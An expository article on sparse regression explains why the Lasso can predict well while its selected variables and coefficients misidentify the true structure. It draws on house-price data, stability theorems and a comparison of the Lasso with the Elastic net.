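# Sparse prediction versus sparse estimation: why a model can predict well while its coefficients misidentify the true structure

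## What it means to predict well and to estimate well

Linear regression models an outcome as a weighted sum of measured variables, called predictors. For example, the outcome might be the price of a house, and the predictors its floor area, its age and its distance from the centre of town. People fit such models for prediction or estimation. Prediction means calculating a value for an outcome that nobody has seen yet. Estimation means learning the weights themselves, usually because they seem to describe how the outcome comes about. When there are many candidate predictors, analysts often use sparse methods, which give most predictors a weight of exactly zero and so return a short list of variables. A sparse model can predict new cases accurately even when its variables and weights are far from the ones that produced the data, so the list may not show which variables matter.

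In symbols, the linear model for one observation is

y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ + ε

where p is the number of candidate predictors, the β's are the true coefficients, and ε is noise with mean zero and variance σ², unrelated to the predictors. The data consist of n such observations. The predictors with non-zero β form the true set. A fitting method returns its own coefficients b₁, …, bₚ, and those that are non-zero form the selected set. Unless the text says otherwise, every predictor is standardised (mean zero, variance one) and the outcome has mean zero, so the model needs no intercept.

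### Penalised regression

The classical method, least squares, chooses the coefficients b that minimize the sum of squared residuals, RSS(b) = Σ(y − b₁x₁ − … − bₚxₚ)². Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, objected that these coefficients often have low bias but vary widely from sample to sample, which hurts prediction, and that a long list of small weights is hard to interpret. Carnegie Mellon's *Lecture Notes 23*, from a statistics course, point out that when p exceeds n, many different coefficient vectors fit every data point exactly, so minimizing RSS does not determine which one to use.

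Penalised regression adds a cost for large coefficients. The three versions that matter here minimise

- ridge regression: RSS(b) + λ Σ bⱼ²
- Lasso: RSS(b) + λ Σ |bⱼ|
- Elastic net: RSS(b) + λ₁ Σ |bⱼ| + λ₂ Σ bⱼ²

The number λ is the penalty weight. Some texts put a factor of ½ or 1/n in front of RSS(b), so the same value of λ may not mean the same thing in two papers. Zou and Hastie (2005) proposed the Elastic net in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*. They multiplied its coefficients by 1 + λ₂ at the end because they found that the two penalties together shrink the coefficients twice. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (Chernozhukov, Hansen and colleagues, 2024) defines the Elastic net without this last step.

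### Why the Lasso gives exact zeros

Suppose a single predictor is scaled so that RSS(b) equals (z − b)² plus a constant, where z is the least-squares coefficient. As b moves from zero towards z, RSS initially falls at a rate of 2|z| per unit of movement, while the Lasso penalty rises at a rate of λ. If 2|z| is smaller than λ, the penalty rises faster than RSS falls, so b stays at exactly zero. The ridge penalty λb² has zero slope at b = 0, so under ridge b is nonzero whenever z is nonzero. The Lasso solution is z moved towards zero by λ/2, or zero if |z| is less than λ/2, while the ridge solution is z/(1 + λ).

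The same formulas hold for many predictors at once as long as they are uncorrelated and scaled in this way. With λ₁ = 2 for the absolute penalty and λ₂ = 1 for the squared one, the values Zou and Hastie used to draw the three methods, they give:

| Least-squares coefficient | Lasso | Ridge | Elastic net before rescaling | Elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 2.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |
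| 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

*Least angle and ℓ1 penalized regression* (Hesterberg, Choi and colleagues, 2008) describes the ridge penalty as pushing a coefficient towards zero with a force proportional to its size, and the Lasso penalty as pushing every non-zero coefficient with the same force. Ridge therefore takes 2.5 off the largest coefficient in the table, while the Lasso takes off only 1.

The Lasso and Elastic net columns are identical because the predictors are uncorrelated. Zou and Hastie proved that the rescaled Elastic net is equivalent to a Lasso run after dividing every correlation between predictors by 1 + λ₂. Any difference between the two methods in practice comes from correlated predictors or from how the analyst tunes them.

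The zeros also have a geometric explanation. Minimising with a penalty is equivalent to minimising RSS(b) under a cap on the size of the coefficients. *High-Dimensional Data with Measurement Error* (2026) describes the Lasso's cap for two predictors, |b₁| + |b₂| ≤ t, as a diamond with its corners on the axes. The contours of RSS(b) are ellipses, and the solution is the first point where a growing ellipse touches the diamond. This point is often a corner, where one coefficient is zero. The ridge cap is a circle, so it has no corners.

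When predictors are correlated, whether the Lasso sets a coefficient to zero depends on the other variables in the model. Chernozhukov and colleagues show that the Lasso drops predictor j when 2|Σ rᵢxᵢⱼ| is below λ, where the residuals rᵢ are the part of the outcome that the fitted model leaves unexplained. A zero therefore means that the predictor would add too little to the variables already in the model. It may still be strongly related to the outcome and may belong to the true set.

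The non-zero coefficients also need careful interpretation, because the Lasso shrinks them too. In the prostate-cancer data that Tibshirani analysed, the Lasso and best-subset selection (which searches for the subset of predictors with the best fit and applies no shrinkage) kept the same three of eight clinical measures: cancer volume, prostate weight and seminal vesicle invasion. Their respective coefficients were 0.65, 0.25 and 0.28 under subset selection and 0.56, 0.10 and 0.16 under the Lasso, so the two estimates for prostate weight differed by more than a factor of two.

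### Choosing the penalty weight

At λ = 0, the Lasso is least squares. As λ grows, the coefficients shrink and, as *Guidelines for LASSO and derivatives use under different dependence and scale structures* (2025) notes, more of them become zero, until all of them are. Analysts usually choose λ by cross-validation.

Five-fold cross-validation splits the data into five parts. For each λ on a grid, it fits the model on four parts, predicts the outcomes in the fifth, and records the average squared error, repeating this until each part has been held out once. It then selects the λ with the lowest average of the five errors. Tibshirani used a grid of 15 settings, which made 75 fits in all.

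Cross-validation scores each λ by the gaps between actual and predicted outcomes. The score does not include the true coefficients, which the analyst does not know. So cross-validation can show that one λ predicts better than another, but it does not directly show which λ gives coefficients closer to the truth or a better list of variables. A λ chosen for one predictor may not even suit a closely related one. Chernozhukov and colleagues warn against using the λ that cross-validation picked for the Lasso to select variables for a new least-squares fit, because that combination tends to predict poorly.

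### Three goals, three measures

The Carnegie Mellon notes set out the quantities an analyst might want to be small:

- Prediction error is the expected value of (y − ŷ)² on a new observation, where ŷ is the model's prediction. Part of it is the noise variance σ², which no model can remove. The remainder is the excess prediction error.
- Estimation error is the sum of squared differences between fitted and true coefficients, Σ(bⱼ − βⱼ)².
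- Support recovery has an all-or-nothing measure, the probability that the selected set differs from the true set. One wrong variable counts as failure, however small its coefficient.

A method can do well on one of these and badly on another. In his first simulation, Tibshirani drew samples of 20 observations on eight moderately correlated predictors, with true coefficients (3, 1.5, 0, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0) and a noise variance of 9. The Lasso, tuned by a shortcut form of cross-validation, had the lowest median excess prediction error of any method he tried, at 1.93, compared with 2.44 for best-subset selection and 2.79 for least squares. But it picked exactly the right three variables in only 2.5% of the simulations, while subset selection did so in 24%. The Lasso's mistakes were mostly to include extra variables. Its selected set contained all three true variables in 95.5% of the simulations,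 compared with 53.5% for subset selection. The Lasso's errors are probably preferable for someone screening variables for further study.

Support recovery can also fail in ways that don't matter in practice. Chernozhukov and colleagues simulated 300 observations on 1,000 uncorrelated predictors whose true coefficients were 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on down to one millionth. The Lasso kept the two predictors with the largest coefficients and missed the other 998, which also belong to the true set. Leaving them out did little harm to prediction or estimation, because the squares of their coefficients add up to only about 0.02, compared with a noise variance of 1.

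Conversely, a Lasso with a large λ may select exactly the right variables but shrink their coefficients so much that its estimation error is large. The Lasso provably meets each goal under certain conditions, and those for support recovery are the strictest.

### The excess-error identity

Prediction error and estimation error are tied together by a formula. Write x for the vector of predictors of a new observation, β for the true coefficients and b for the fitted ones. The model's error on the new observation is

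y − b'x = ε − (b − β)'x

where b'x is shorthand for the weighted sum b₁x₁ + … + bₚxₚ. Square both sides and take the average over new observations. The noise contributes σ². The cross term, −2ε(b − β)'x, averages to zero because the noise is uncorrelated with the predictors. What remains is the average of ((b − β)'x)², and since the predictors have mean zero this equals (b − β)'Σ(b − β), where Σ is their covariance matrix. So

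prediction error = σ² + (b − β)'Σ(b − β)

Tibshirani used this form to score his simulations. Bratsberg, Thoresen and Goeman (2025) use the same expression in *Bad estimation, good prediction*, but replace Σ with the sample covariance matrix.

Estimation error is (b − β)'(b − β), the same expression without Σ in the middle. If the predictors are standardised and uncorrelated, Σ is the identity matrix and the two errors are equal, so a model that predicts nearly as well as possible must also have nearly the right coefficients. When the predictors are correlated, a model can predict well with the wrong coefficients. The coefficient error b − β defines a combination of the predictors, and prediction error depends on how much that combination varies across observations. If it hardly varies, the coefficient error adds almost nothing to prediction error.

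Two predictors are enough to show the size of the effect. Let their correlation be ρ, and write d₁ and d₂ for the errors in the two coefficients. The excess prediction error works out as

½(1 + ρ)(d₁ + d₂)² + ½(1 − ρ)(d₁ − d₂)²

With ρ = 0.99 the weights are 0.995 on the error in the sum of the coefficients and 0.005 on the error in their difference. Good prediction pins down the sum and says very little about how to divide it. Suppose the true coefficients are (1, 1) and a method returns (2, 0), dropping one relevant variable and doubling the other:

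| Fitted coefficients | Squared estimation error | Excess prediction error, ρ = 0.99 | Excess prediction error, ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 0.02 | 2 |
| (5, −3) | 32 | 0.32 | 32 |
| (2, 2) | 2 | 3.98 | 2 |

The fits (2, 0) and (2, 2) are equally far from the true coefficients, but at ρ = 0.99 the excess prediction error of (2, 2) is 199 times that of (2, 0). Even (5, −3), which gets the sign of one coefficient wrong, predicts far better than (2, 2).

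It takes a large test set to distinguish the fit (2, 0) from the true coefficients by prediction error. If the noise variance is 1, the fit's prediction error is 1.02 and that of the true coefficients is 1.00. With normally distributed data, this gap reaches twice its standard error at about 800 fresh observations. Many studies have fewer than that in total, including the data used to fit the model.

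The Lasso penalty cannot distinguish (1, 1) from (2, 0), because the absolute values sum to 2 in both cases. The squares sum to 2 for (1, 1) and 4 for (2, 0), so ridge regression and the Elastic net favor (1, 1). This is the simplest case of sharing weight among correlated variables, which Zou and Hastie wanted the Elastic net to do.

Good prediction can accompany poor estimation even without sparsity. For least squares, the Carnegie Mellon notes give the expected excess error at the observed data points as σ²p/n, whatever the correlations among the predictors. With two predictors, 100 observations and a noise variance of 1, that is 0.02. The expected estimation error does depend on the correlations. It is 0.02 when the predictors are uncorrelated and about 1.0, or fifty times larger, when their correlation is 0.99. A sparse fit of (2, 0) looks like a finding that the second variable is irrelevant,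 whereas least squares would at least report wide standard errors for both coefficients.

In the identity, Σ describes the population in which the model makes its predictions, so the same coefficient errors can add little prediction error in one population and much more in another. Suppose the two predictors have a correlation of 0.99 where the analyst collected the data, but the model is then used where they are uncorrelated. The excess error of (2, 0) rises from 0.02 to 2, as the last column of the table shows. Hesterberg and colleagues found a real example of this risk in data on 442 diabetes patients. Two blood measurements with a correlation of 0.90 received large coefficients of opposite sign once the penalty was weak enough. The two terms largely cancelled in predictions for the observed patients, but the paper warns that predictions may become unstable for new patients in whom the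 two measurements are related differently.

### Three meanings of "true structure"

So far β has meant the coefficients in the equation that generated the data. In a simulation this meaning is clear, because somebody wrote the equation. With real data there may be no such equation in the measured variables, and "the true coefficients" can mean two other things.

One is the best linear predictor, meaning the coefficients that would minimise the average squared error over the whole population. They exist whether or not the true relationship is linear. Chernozhukov and colleagues derive their defining property, which is that the part of the outcome they leave unexplained is uncorrelated with every predictor. The derivation of the identity required nothing more of the noise, so the identity still holds when β stands for the best linear predictor and σ² for the variance of the unexplained part.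 Accurate prediction on new data is therefore evidence about "the" coefficients when that means those of the best linear predictor.

The best linear predictor, however, depends on which other variables are in the data set. Suppose an outcome equals a hidden trait with variance 1 plus some noise, and two tests each measure the trait with an independent error of variance 1. The test scores have coefficients of zero in the equation that generates the outcome, since only the trait enters it, but coefficients of 1/3 each in the best linear predictor. Adding a third test of the same kind changes all three coefficients to 1/4, even though the trait and the outcome are the same as before. Bratsberg and colleagues assume that hidden factors of this sort drive the gene data they study, and they treat the best linear predictor as the truth when measuring estimation error. A different choice of truth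 would give a different estimation error for the same fitted model.

The other meaning is causal. The causal effect of a predictor is how much the outcome would change if someone intervened to change that predictor. In the test example it is zero, because altering a recorded score does not change the trait. Even a correct generating equation does not always give the causal effect directly. If y = x₁ + x₂ + ε, and raising x₁ by one unit also raises x₂ by half a unit, then the coefficient of x₁ is 1 but its full effect is 1.5.

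Chernozhukov and colleagues illustrate the gap between predictive and causal coefficients with 9,212 toy cars on sale at Amazon. They regressed the logarithm of a sales measure, based on sales rank, on the logarithm of price. The 95% confidence interval for the slope ran from −0.008 to 0.050, so more expensive cars sold about as well as cheap ones or slightly better. That may describe the market correctly, but it would be terrible advice for a seller, because popular brands both sell more and charge more. After they adjusted for 11,546 product features with a method built on penalised regression, the interval was −0.10 to −0.029. A more flexible model that also adjusted for the text of the product pages gave an interval of −0.21 to −0.13.

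Held-out data show how well a model predicts sales at the prices that sellers actually set, but not which of these intervals is closest to the effect of changing a price. That depends on whether the features capture everything that affects both price and demand, and the data are not enough to test this fully.

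## House prices: similar accuracy from different variables

With real data nobody knows the true coefficients, but researchers can still check whether a sparse model selects the same variables when it is refitted to different samples. Mullainathan and Spiess (2017) did this with house prices in *Machine Learning: An Applied Econometric Approach*. They used data on 51,808 owner-occupied homes from the 2011 American Housing Survey, with 150 variables on each home and its location, such as floor area, number of rooms and census region. The outcome was the logarithm of the home's value. They fitted several methods to a random 10,000 homes and measured accuracy on the other 41,808 by R², the share of the variance in the outcome that the predictions account for.

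| Method | R², training homes | R², held-out homes | 95% interval, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 47.3% | 41.7% | 39.7% to 43.7% |
| Lasso | 46.0% | 43.3% | 41.5% to 45.2% |
| Random forest | 85.1% | 45.5% | 43.6% to 47.5% |

The random forest averages 700 decision trees, each of which groups homes using a series of yes-or-no questions. Its drop from 85.1% on the training homes to 45.5% on other homes shows why accuracy on the training homes is a poor guide to accuracy on new ones.

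The Lasso's lead over least squares is small, and the intervals overlap. These intervals treat each fitted model as fixed, so they leave out how much R² would change with a different training sample. The two models have similar overall scores, but their relative accuracy varies with price. In the middle three fifths of the price range, the Lasso's average squared error was 10 to 13% lower than that of least squares, while among the most expensive homes it was about 2% higher.

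The fitted Lasso did not use the number of dining rooms. Mullainathan and Spiess note that one could easily conclude from this that dining rooms are unimportant for prices, given the other variables in the data. They tested whether such conclusions hold up by refitting the Lasso to other homes from the same survey.

### Ten fits with one penalty weight

Mullainathan and Spiess (2017, online appendix) drew a random tenth of the 51,808 homes, fitted the Lasso to it at many values of λ, and kept the value that best predicted prices for the remaining homes. They then divided the whole data set into ten non-overlapping subsets of about 5,180 homes and fitted a Lasso to each with that λ. Their chart of the results has a row for each variable and a column for each subset, with a black cell wherever the coefficient is non-zero.

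They fixed λ because choosing it by cross-validation would have added another source of instability. If they had tuned λ separately on each subset, two fits could have differed just because one had a heavier penalty. With a common λ, any difference in the selected variables comes from which homes are in each subset. According to the appendix, repeating the cross-validation within each subset could give similar results.

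Each of the ten fits left more than half of the variables unused, but a variable used in one fit was often unused in the next. Mullainathan and Spiess found "few stable patterns overall", although R² stayed "roughly constant" from subset to subset. Their chart shows that selection was unstable, but they don't measure how much the selected sets overlapped. The comparison is still a fair test of replication, since each subset is like a separate survey of 5,180 homes.

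Their explanation is that correlated variables, such as floor area and the number of rooms, can stand in for each other when predicting prices, so which one the Lasso selects depends on the sample. Some of the redundancy is deliberate. In the appendix, they recommend including coarse versions of variables alongside fine ones, such as census regions as well as states, because this can help a penalised model predict.

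### How much correlation it takes

Two predictors are enough to work out when the Lasso drops one of a correlated pair. Let c₁ and c₂ be their sample covariances with the outcome and ρ their correlation. As long as both coefficients are positive, the Lasso solution satisfies

b₁ + ρb₂ = c₁ − λ/2n

ρb₁ + b₂ = c₂ − λ/2n

Subtracting one equation from the other gives b₁ − b₂ = (c₁ − c₂)/(1 − ρ). The smaller coefficient reaches zero when the difference between the two equals their sum, S = b₁ + b₂, so the Lasso drops a variable once c₁ and c₂ differ by more than (1 − ρ)S. If the true coefficients are equal, the difference between c₁ and c₂ is due only to chance and has a standard deviation of √(2(1 − ρ)σ²/n).

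This example uses numbers like those of the house data, with 5,180 homes and a noise variance of 0.656, which was the Lasso's average squared error on the held-out homes. At a correlation of 0.9, the Lasso almost always keeps both variables in a strong pair with S = 0.5, where a home one standard deviation above average on both is worth about 65% more. In a weak pair with S = 0.05 and the same correlation, it drops one variable in about 32% of samples and is equally likely to drop either. The strong pair would need a correlation of 0.999 to be that unstable.

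Omitting one variable from the weak pair barely affects accuracy. If the true coefficients are (0.025, 0.025) and the fitted ones are (0.05, 0), R² falls by about 0.01 percentage points.

So the variables that appear and disappear in the chart are probably mostly those with small effects and near-duplicates. Floor area and the number of rooms may be a less typical example than they seem. A weak variable can also appear and disappear without another variable replacing it, if its coefficient is close to the threshold at which the Lasso sets it to zero.

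Mullainathan and Spiess conclude that methods of this kind are tools for predicting outcomes, and that analysts should not read the coefficients as estimates of an underlying model. They add that the penalty can favour a simpler but wrong model, and that the Lasso can bias a variable's coefficient by excluding another variable correlated with it. They accept that a model that predicts well must have found some structure, but they object to treating the selected variables as a description of it.

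### Many models that nearly tie

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, described the general problem that many different equations often have about the same error. He named it the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which witnesses tell very different stories about the same incident. With 30 candidate variables, there are 142,506 ways to choose five for a regression. Analysts usually report the regression with the lowest residual sum of squares, but many others are generally within 1% of that minimum.

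Breiman gives three equations to illustrate what such near-ties could look like. Together they use 14 different variables, and only one appears twice, with a coefficient of −0.6 in one equation and −13.2 in another. An analyst would draw a different conclusion about which variables matter from each equation. With 150 variables, as in the house data, there are about 592 million possible five-variable models.

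When two models predict almost equally well, chance can determine which one fits a sample better. Suppose model A truly has 1% less error than model B, and their predictions typically differ by a fifth of the noise's standard deviation. In a sample of 100 observations, the difference in their RSS varies by about 4% of the total, so B has the lower RSS roughly 40% of the time. With 10,000 observations, the difference varies by only 0.4%, and this almost never happens. But a model with only 0.1% more error than A would still have the lower RSS about 40% of the time, and with millions of candidates, some may well be that close.

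A small change in the data can therefore lead to a very different model. In Breiman's experiments, removing a random 2 or 3% of the training data could produce quite a different decision tree with almost the same test error. Breiman says the same happens when analysts prune a regression from 15 variables to 4. There are 1,365 possible four-variable models, and a slight change in the data will quite possibly change which one is selected.

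Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, restates the implication that people who model how the data arose would not be able to determine which model generated them. This depends on the amount of data. As the sample grows, any two models can eventually be distinguished unless they make identical predictions, as when one variable is an exact copy of another. In practice, the sample is finite and there are many competing models, so Rudin's conclusion often holds.

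Breiman's remedy was to average over many competing models. Other resampling methods measure how often each variable is selected. *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) argues for reporting several stable models and noting which variables can replace each other.

### Why a sparse algorithm cannot be stable

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2012) proved in *Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable* that some of this conflict is unavoidable. Both "sparse" and "stable" have technical meanings here.

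Stability measures how much a model's prediction error on a new observation changes when we delete one of its n training observations and refit the model. The stability bound is the largest possible change across all training sets, deleted observations and new observations. An algorithm is uniformly stable if this bound shrinks towards zero as n grows. For ridge regression, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

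In the theorem, an algorithm is sparse if, when two predictors are identical, some optimal solution gives weight to only one of them. The Lasso meets this definition because moving weight from a predictor to its copy changes neither the fit nor the sum of the coefficients' absolute values.

The proof uses the fact that the Lasso can have several optimal solutions when predictors are identical. Suppose a data set contains a predictor and an exact copy of it, and the Lasso gives them a combined coefficient of 2. Then (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both optimal. Now add an unusual observation in which the first copy is 0, the second is 5 and the outcome is 0. The coefficients (2, 0) predict this outcome exactly, so they remain optimal. Without this observation, the Lasso could just as well return (0, 2), which predicts 10 for it. Deleting this one observation can therefore change its prediction from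 0 to 10, however many other observations there are.

Xu and colleagues apply the same construction to a data set in which every predictor has a copy. They choose the odd observation so that the error is the largest the Lasso could make with the original predictors. The stability bound therefore cannot shrink as n grows.

A better rule for breaking ties would not make the Lasso stable. Suppose the Lasso always split the weight equally, so that without the odd observation it returned (1, 1) and predicted 5. Adding the odd observation would still move the solution all the way to (2, 0) and the prediction to 0, because the move does not increase the penalty.

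### Where the Elastic net falls

The theorem does not apply to the Elastic net, which also sets coefficients to exactly zero but is not sparse in the theorem's sense. Its squared penalty ensures that there is only one best solution. Swapping two identical predictors leaves the problem unchanged, so that solution must give them equal coefficients. The Elastic net can therefore drop both copies or keep both, but not keep just one.

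*Sufficient Conditions for Uniform Stability of Regularization Algorithms* (Wibisono, Rosasco and Poggio, 2009) proves that the Elastic net is uniformly stable. The proof uses the curvature of the squared penalty. At the midpoint between two different coefficient vectors, this penalty is lower than the average of its values at the two vectors, and the gap grows with the distance between them. A single observation out of n can therefore move the solution only a short way. The absolute penalty lacks this curvature between (2, 0) and (0, 2), where its value is constant, so the proof does not cover the Lasso.

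The difference shows up in the example with the odd observation. Let the Elastic net also have a combined coefficient of 2 without that observation, and set λ₂ to a tenth of the number of other observations:

| Other observations | Change in prediction, Lasso | Change in prediction, Elastic net |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.58 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.06 |

The improvement depends on λ₂ growing with the sample size. When the penalised criterion uses RSS without dividing it by n, Wibisono and colleagues' stability bound is proportional to 1/λ₂. An Elastic net with a very small squared penalty is therefore formally stable, but the bound is too large to guarantee much.

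The squared penalty also makes selection more stable, but it keeps more variables. For the weak pair of house variables above, with a correlation of 0.9, setting λ₂ to a tenth of n cuts the chance of dropping one of them from 32% to about 6%. *Elastic-Net Regularization in Learning Theory* (De Mol, De Vito and Rosasco, 2008) shows this trade-off with two predictors that are exactly proportional in the sample. The Lasso puts all the weight on the one with the larger scale, since it needs a smaller coefficient for the same prediction. If the two scales are nearly equal and vary a little from sample to sample, the Lasso switches between the variables. The Elastic net shifts weight smoothly from one to the other and keeps both when their scales are close.

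The Elastic net's coefficients can be stable across samples and still be wrong. De Mol and colleagues prove that they converge to a definite limit as the data grow and λ shrinks at a suitable rate. When several coefficient vectors give the same predictions, the limit is the one with the smallest penalty. If two predictors are identical and the equation that generated the data used only one of them, with coefficients (2, 0), the Elastic net's estimates would be close to (1, 1) in every large sample.

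### How far the theorem reaches

Xu and colleagues' stability theorem concerns worst-case prediction error, whereas Mullainathan and Spiess's house-price chart shows the selected variables changing while average accuracy stays steady. If a Lasso switched from (2, 0) to (0, 2), its coefficients would be very unstable, but its predictions would stay the same for every home on which the two copies agree. The proof needs a home on which the copies disagree completely, even though they agree on all the others.

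The theorem is also consistent with the Lasso predicting well. Uniform stability is sufficient, but not necessary, for a model's training error to be a reliable guide to its error on new data. Wibisono and colleagues leave open whether the Lasso satisfies a weaker kind of stability that would also be sufficient. The held-out R² of 43.3% is direct evidence that the Lasso predicted well here.

Linear models that predict well must roughly agree in their predictions. If two models each have an excess prediction error of e, the average squared difference between their predictions is at most 4e. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.99 and true coefficients (1, 1), the fits (2, 0) and (0, 2) each have an excess error of 0.02. The average squared difference between their predictions is 0.08, which equals the 4e limit. The squared distance between their coefficients is 8, a hundred times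 larger.

This guarantee holds only on average, so it provides little assurance about unusual houses. A Lasso model that keeps floor area and another that keeps the number of rooms might predict almost the same price for an ordinary suburban house but very different prices for a large open-plan loft. If the survey includes few lofts, this difference will barely affect R².

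## Two hidden factors and six measurements: Lasso against Elastic net

The Elastic net's coefficients are more stable than the Lasso's, which makes it look like the better method for explaining an outcome. Zou and Hastie argued for it with a small artificial example. Two hidden factors, Z₁ and Z₂, are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 20. The outcome is

y = Z₁ + 0.1Z₂ + ε

where ε has variance 1. The analyst does not see the factors, only three noisy measurements of each:

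x₁ = Z₁ + e₁, x₂ = −Z₁ + e₂, x₃ = Z₁ + e₃

x₄ = Z₂ + e₄, x₅ = −Z₂ + e₅, x₆ = Z₂ + e₆

Z₁ is like the temperature of a room, and x₁, x₂ and x₃ are like readings from three thermometers, the second with its scale reversed. Each measurement error has a variance of 1/16, compared with 33.3 for each factor. Any two measurements of the same factor therefore have a correlation of 0.998 or −0.998, while measurements of different factors are uncorrelated.

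### The best linear coefficients

None of the six measurements appears in the equation for y, so strictly speaking their true coefficients are all zero. The useful target is the best linear predictor. The coefficients below are in the original units because all six measurements have the same variance.

Flip the sign of x₂, so that the first three measurements are interchangeable and must have the same coefficient w. Their weighted sum is then 3wZ₁ plus w times the three errors. As a prediction of Z₁ it has an average squared error, after centring, of

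33.3(1 − 3w)² + 3w²/16

This is smallest at w = 33.3/(3 × 33.3 + 1/16) = 0.333. Restoring the sign of x₂ gives coefficients of 0.333, −0.333 and 0.333 for the first group. The second group's coefficients are a tenth as large, at 0.033, −0.033 and 0.033.

Averaging three measurements cancels some of their errors. The best predictor based on x₁ alone predicts Z₁ with a mean squared error of 0.062, and using all three measurements cuts this to 0.021. Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, prove more generally that each extra noisy measurement of a hidden factor improves prediction, provided the weights are inversely proportional to the error variances. Equal weights are best here only because the three measurements are equally noisy.

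The second group, which Zou and Hastie call "trivial", is trivial only compared with the first. The term 0.1Z₂ has a variance of 0.33, a third of the noise variance. Ignoring the second factor reduces accuracy about eight times as much as using only one measurement of each factor.

### What each method does with near-copies

If the three measurements of Z₁ were exact copies (after flipping x₂), the Lasso would have many equally good solutions, including (1, 0, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), while the Elastic net would have only one, with equal weights. Zou and Hastie prove that every penalty with the Elastic net's kind of curvature, called strict convexity, gives exact copies equal weights.

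Small differences between near-copies determine how the Lasso divides the weight among them, but the division is mostly due to chance. With the 100 observations that Zou and Hastie generated, the least-squares coefficient of each measurement has a standard error of about 0.33. This is as large as the coefficient in the first group and ten times as large in the second, so the data give the Lasso only noisy information about how to divide the weight. When Zou and Hastie plotted the coefficients as the penalty decreased, the Lasso's curves were unstable and did not show the groups. The Elastic net's curves, with λ₂ = 0.5, were smooth, and the three measurements of each factor moved together.

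Many papers had noted that the Lasso tends to keep one variable from a correlated group, but Faletto and Bien say that theirs is the first precise statement with a proof. In their model, the outcome depends on a hidden factor and on a directly observed variable with a slightly smaller effect. The analyst has two equally good measurements of the factor, whose errors shrink as the sample grows. As the penalty relaxes, the Lasso first selects one of the two measurements, with each one's probability of being selected first approaching one half, and then selects the directly observed variable. The second measurement enters later because the first already explains most of what it could add.

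The Lasso can miss the whole group of correlated predictors when the sample is small. Yu and Huang (2025), in *Difference-of-Convex Elastic Net for Compressed Sensing*, simulated 20 observations on 100 predictors. Only the first three were relevant, and their pairwise correlations were 0.99. Over 100 trials, the Lasso selected these three 44%, 16% and 28% of the time, and the Elastic net selected them 78%, 72% and 78% of the time. The Elastic net also selected more irrelevant predictors, 8.65 on average against 5.60 for the Lasso. Yu and Huang count this heavily against it, but it selected more predictors overall, and a smaller share of them were irrelevant, about 79% compared with 86% for the Lasso.

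### The grouping bound

Zou and Hastie also proved a limit on how far apart the Elastic net can push the coefficients of two correlated predictors. They scale each predictor so that its squares sum to one over the sample. On this scale, λ₂ = 0.1 corresponds to the "tenth of n" used for the house-price data. If predictors i and j have correlation ρ and coefficients of the same sign, then before the final rescaling

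|bᵢ − bⱼ| ≤ ‖y‖ √(2(1 − ρ)) / λ₂

where ‖y‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared outcomes. (Their theorem has the sum of the absolute outcomes in place of ‖y‖, which makes the bound much looser in large samples, but the proof yields this tighter one.)

The proof is short. Suppose both coefficients are positive, and let r be the vector of residuals. At the minimum, a small change in bᵢ must not improve the criterion, which requires

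2xᵢ'r = λ₁ + 2λ₂bᵢ

The same holds for j. Subtracting one equation from the other removes λ₁ and leaves

bᵢ − bⱼ = (xᵢ − xⱼ)'r / λ₂

The right-hand side is at most the length of xᵢ − xⱼ times the length of r, divided by λ₂. The length of xᵢ − xⱼ is √(2(1 − ρ)). The residual vector r cannot be longer than y, because setting every coefficient to zero would leave residuals of that length and incur no penalty.

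The argument also works if bⱼ is zero, because xⱼ'r is then at most λ₁/2. The Elastic net can therefore drop one of two near-copies only if the other's coefficient is within the bound. The Lasso has no such bound, and a higher correlation magnifies chance differences between its coefficients, as in the house-price calculation.

The bound is loose in practice. In the six-measurement example with λ₂ = 0.5, it allows two coefficients of about 0.29 to differ by 0.12 in the original units, but they typically differ by about 0.002. With λ₂ = 0.01, it allows a difference of 6.2, which is too large to be useful, while the typical difference is about 0.09.

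The bound depends on the outcome's overall size, but not on which of the two predictors is related to the outcome. *When are novel methods for analyzing complex chemical mixtures in epidemiology beneficial?* (2025) makes this point about studies of people exposed to many chemicals at once, where the Elastic net groups exposures by the patterns among them rather than by their associations with the outcome.

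### The 2025 rerun

Bratsberg and colleagues reran the six-measurement example 100 times and recorded both prediction error and estimation error, measuring the latter from the best linear coefficients. (Their formula uses a factor variance of 1, so it gives 0.327 instead of 0.333, which makes no practical difference.) The Elastic net came much closer to these coefficients, but the Lasso clearly predicted new outcomes better. They concluded that a good sparse estimator is not necessarily a good sparse predictor, and vice versa.

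The comparison uses equal values of s, such as 0.75, for the Lasso and the Elastic net, where s is the sum of a fit's absolute coefficients divided by the same sum for least squares. An analyst would instead tune each method separately, and would tune λ₂ as well. A value of s that suits the Lasso may be a poor choice for the Elastic net.

The result depends heavily on λ₂. Bratsberg and colleagues describe their rerun as the exact same example, and Zou and Hastie had used λ₂ = 0.5. At that value, the squared penalty alone shrinks the combined weight of the first group from 1 to 0.86, and the final rescaling multiplies it by 1.5, giving 1.29. This rescaling would exactly undo the shrinkage if the predictors were uncorrelated, but the weights of nearly identical predictors shrink much less, so the rescaled weight is too large. A larger λ₁ can bring the first group's combined weight back to 1,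 but a λ₁ that large removes the second group from the model.

The errors of such fits follow from the identity linking prediction and estimation error. These figures leave out sampling error:

| Fit | Squared estimation error | Excess prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| One measurement of each factor | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Elastic net, λ₂ = 0.5, λ₁ = 0 | 0.03 | 2.7 |
| Elastic net, λ₂ = 0.5, best λ₁ for prediction | 0.003 | 0.33 |
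| Elastic net, λ₂ = 0.01, λ₁ = 0 | below 0.001 | 0.001 |

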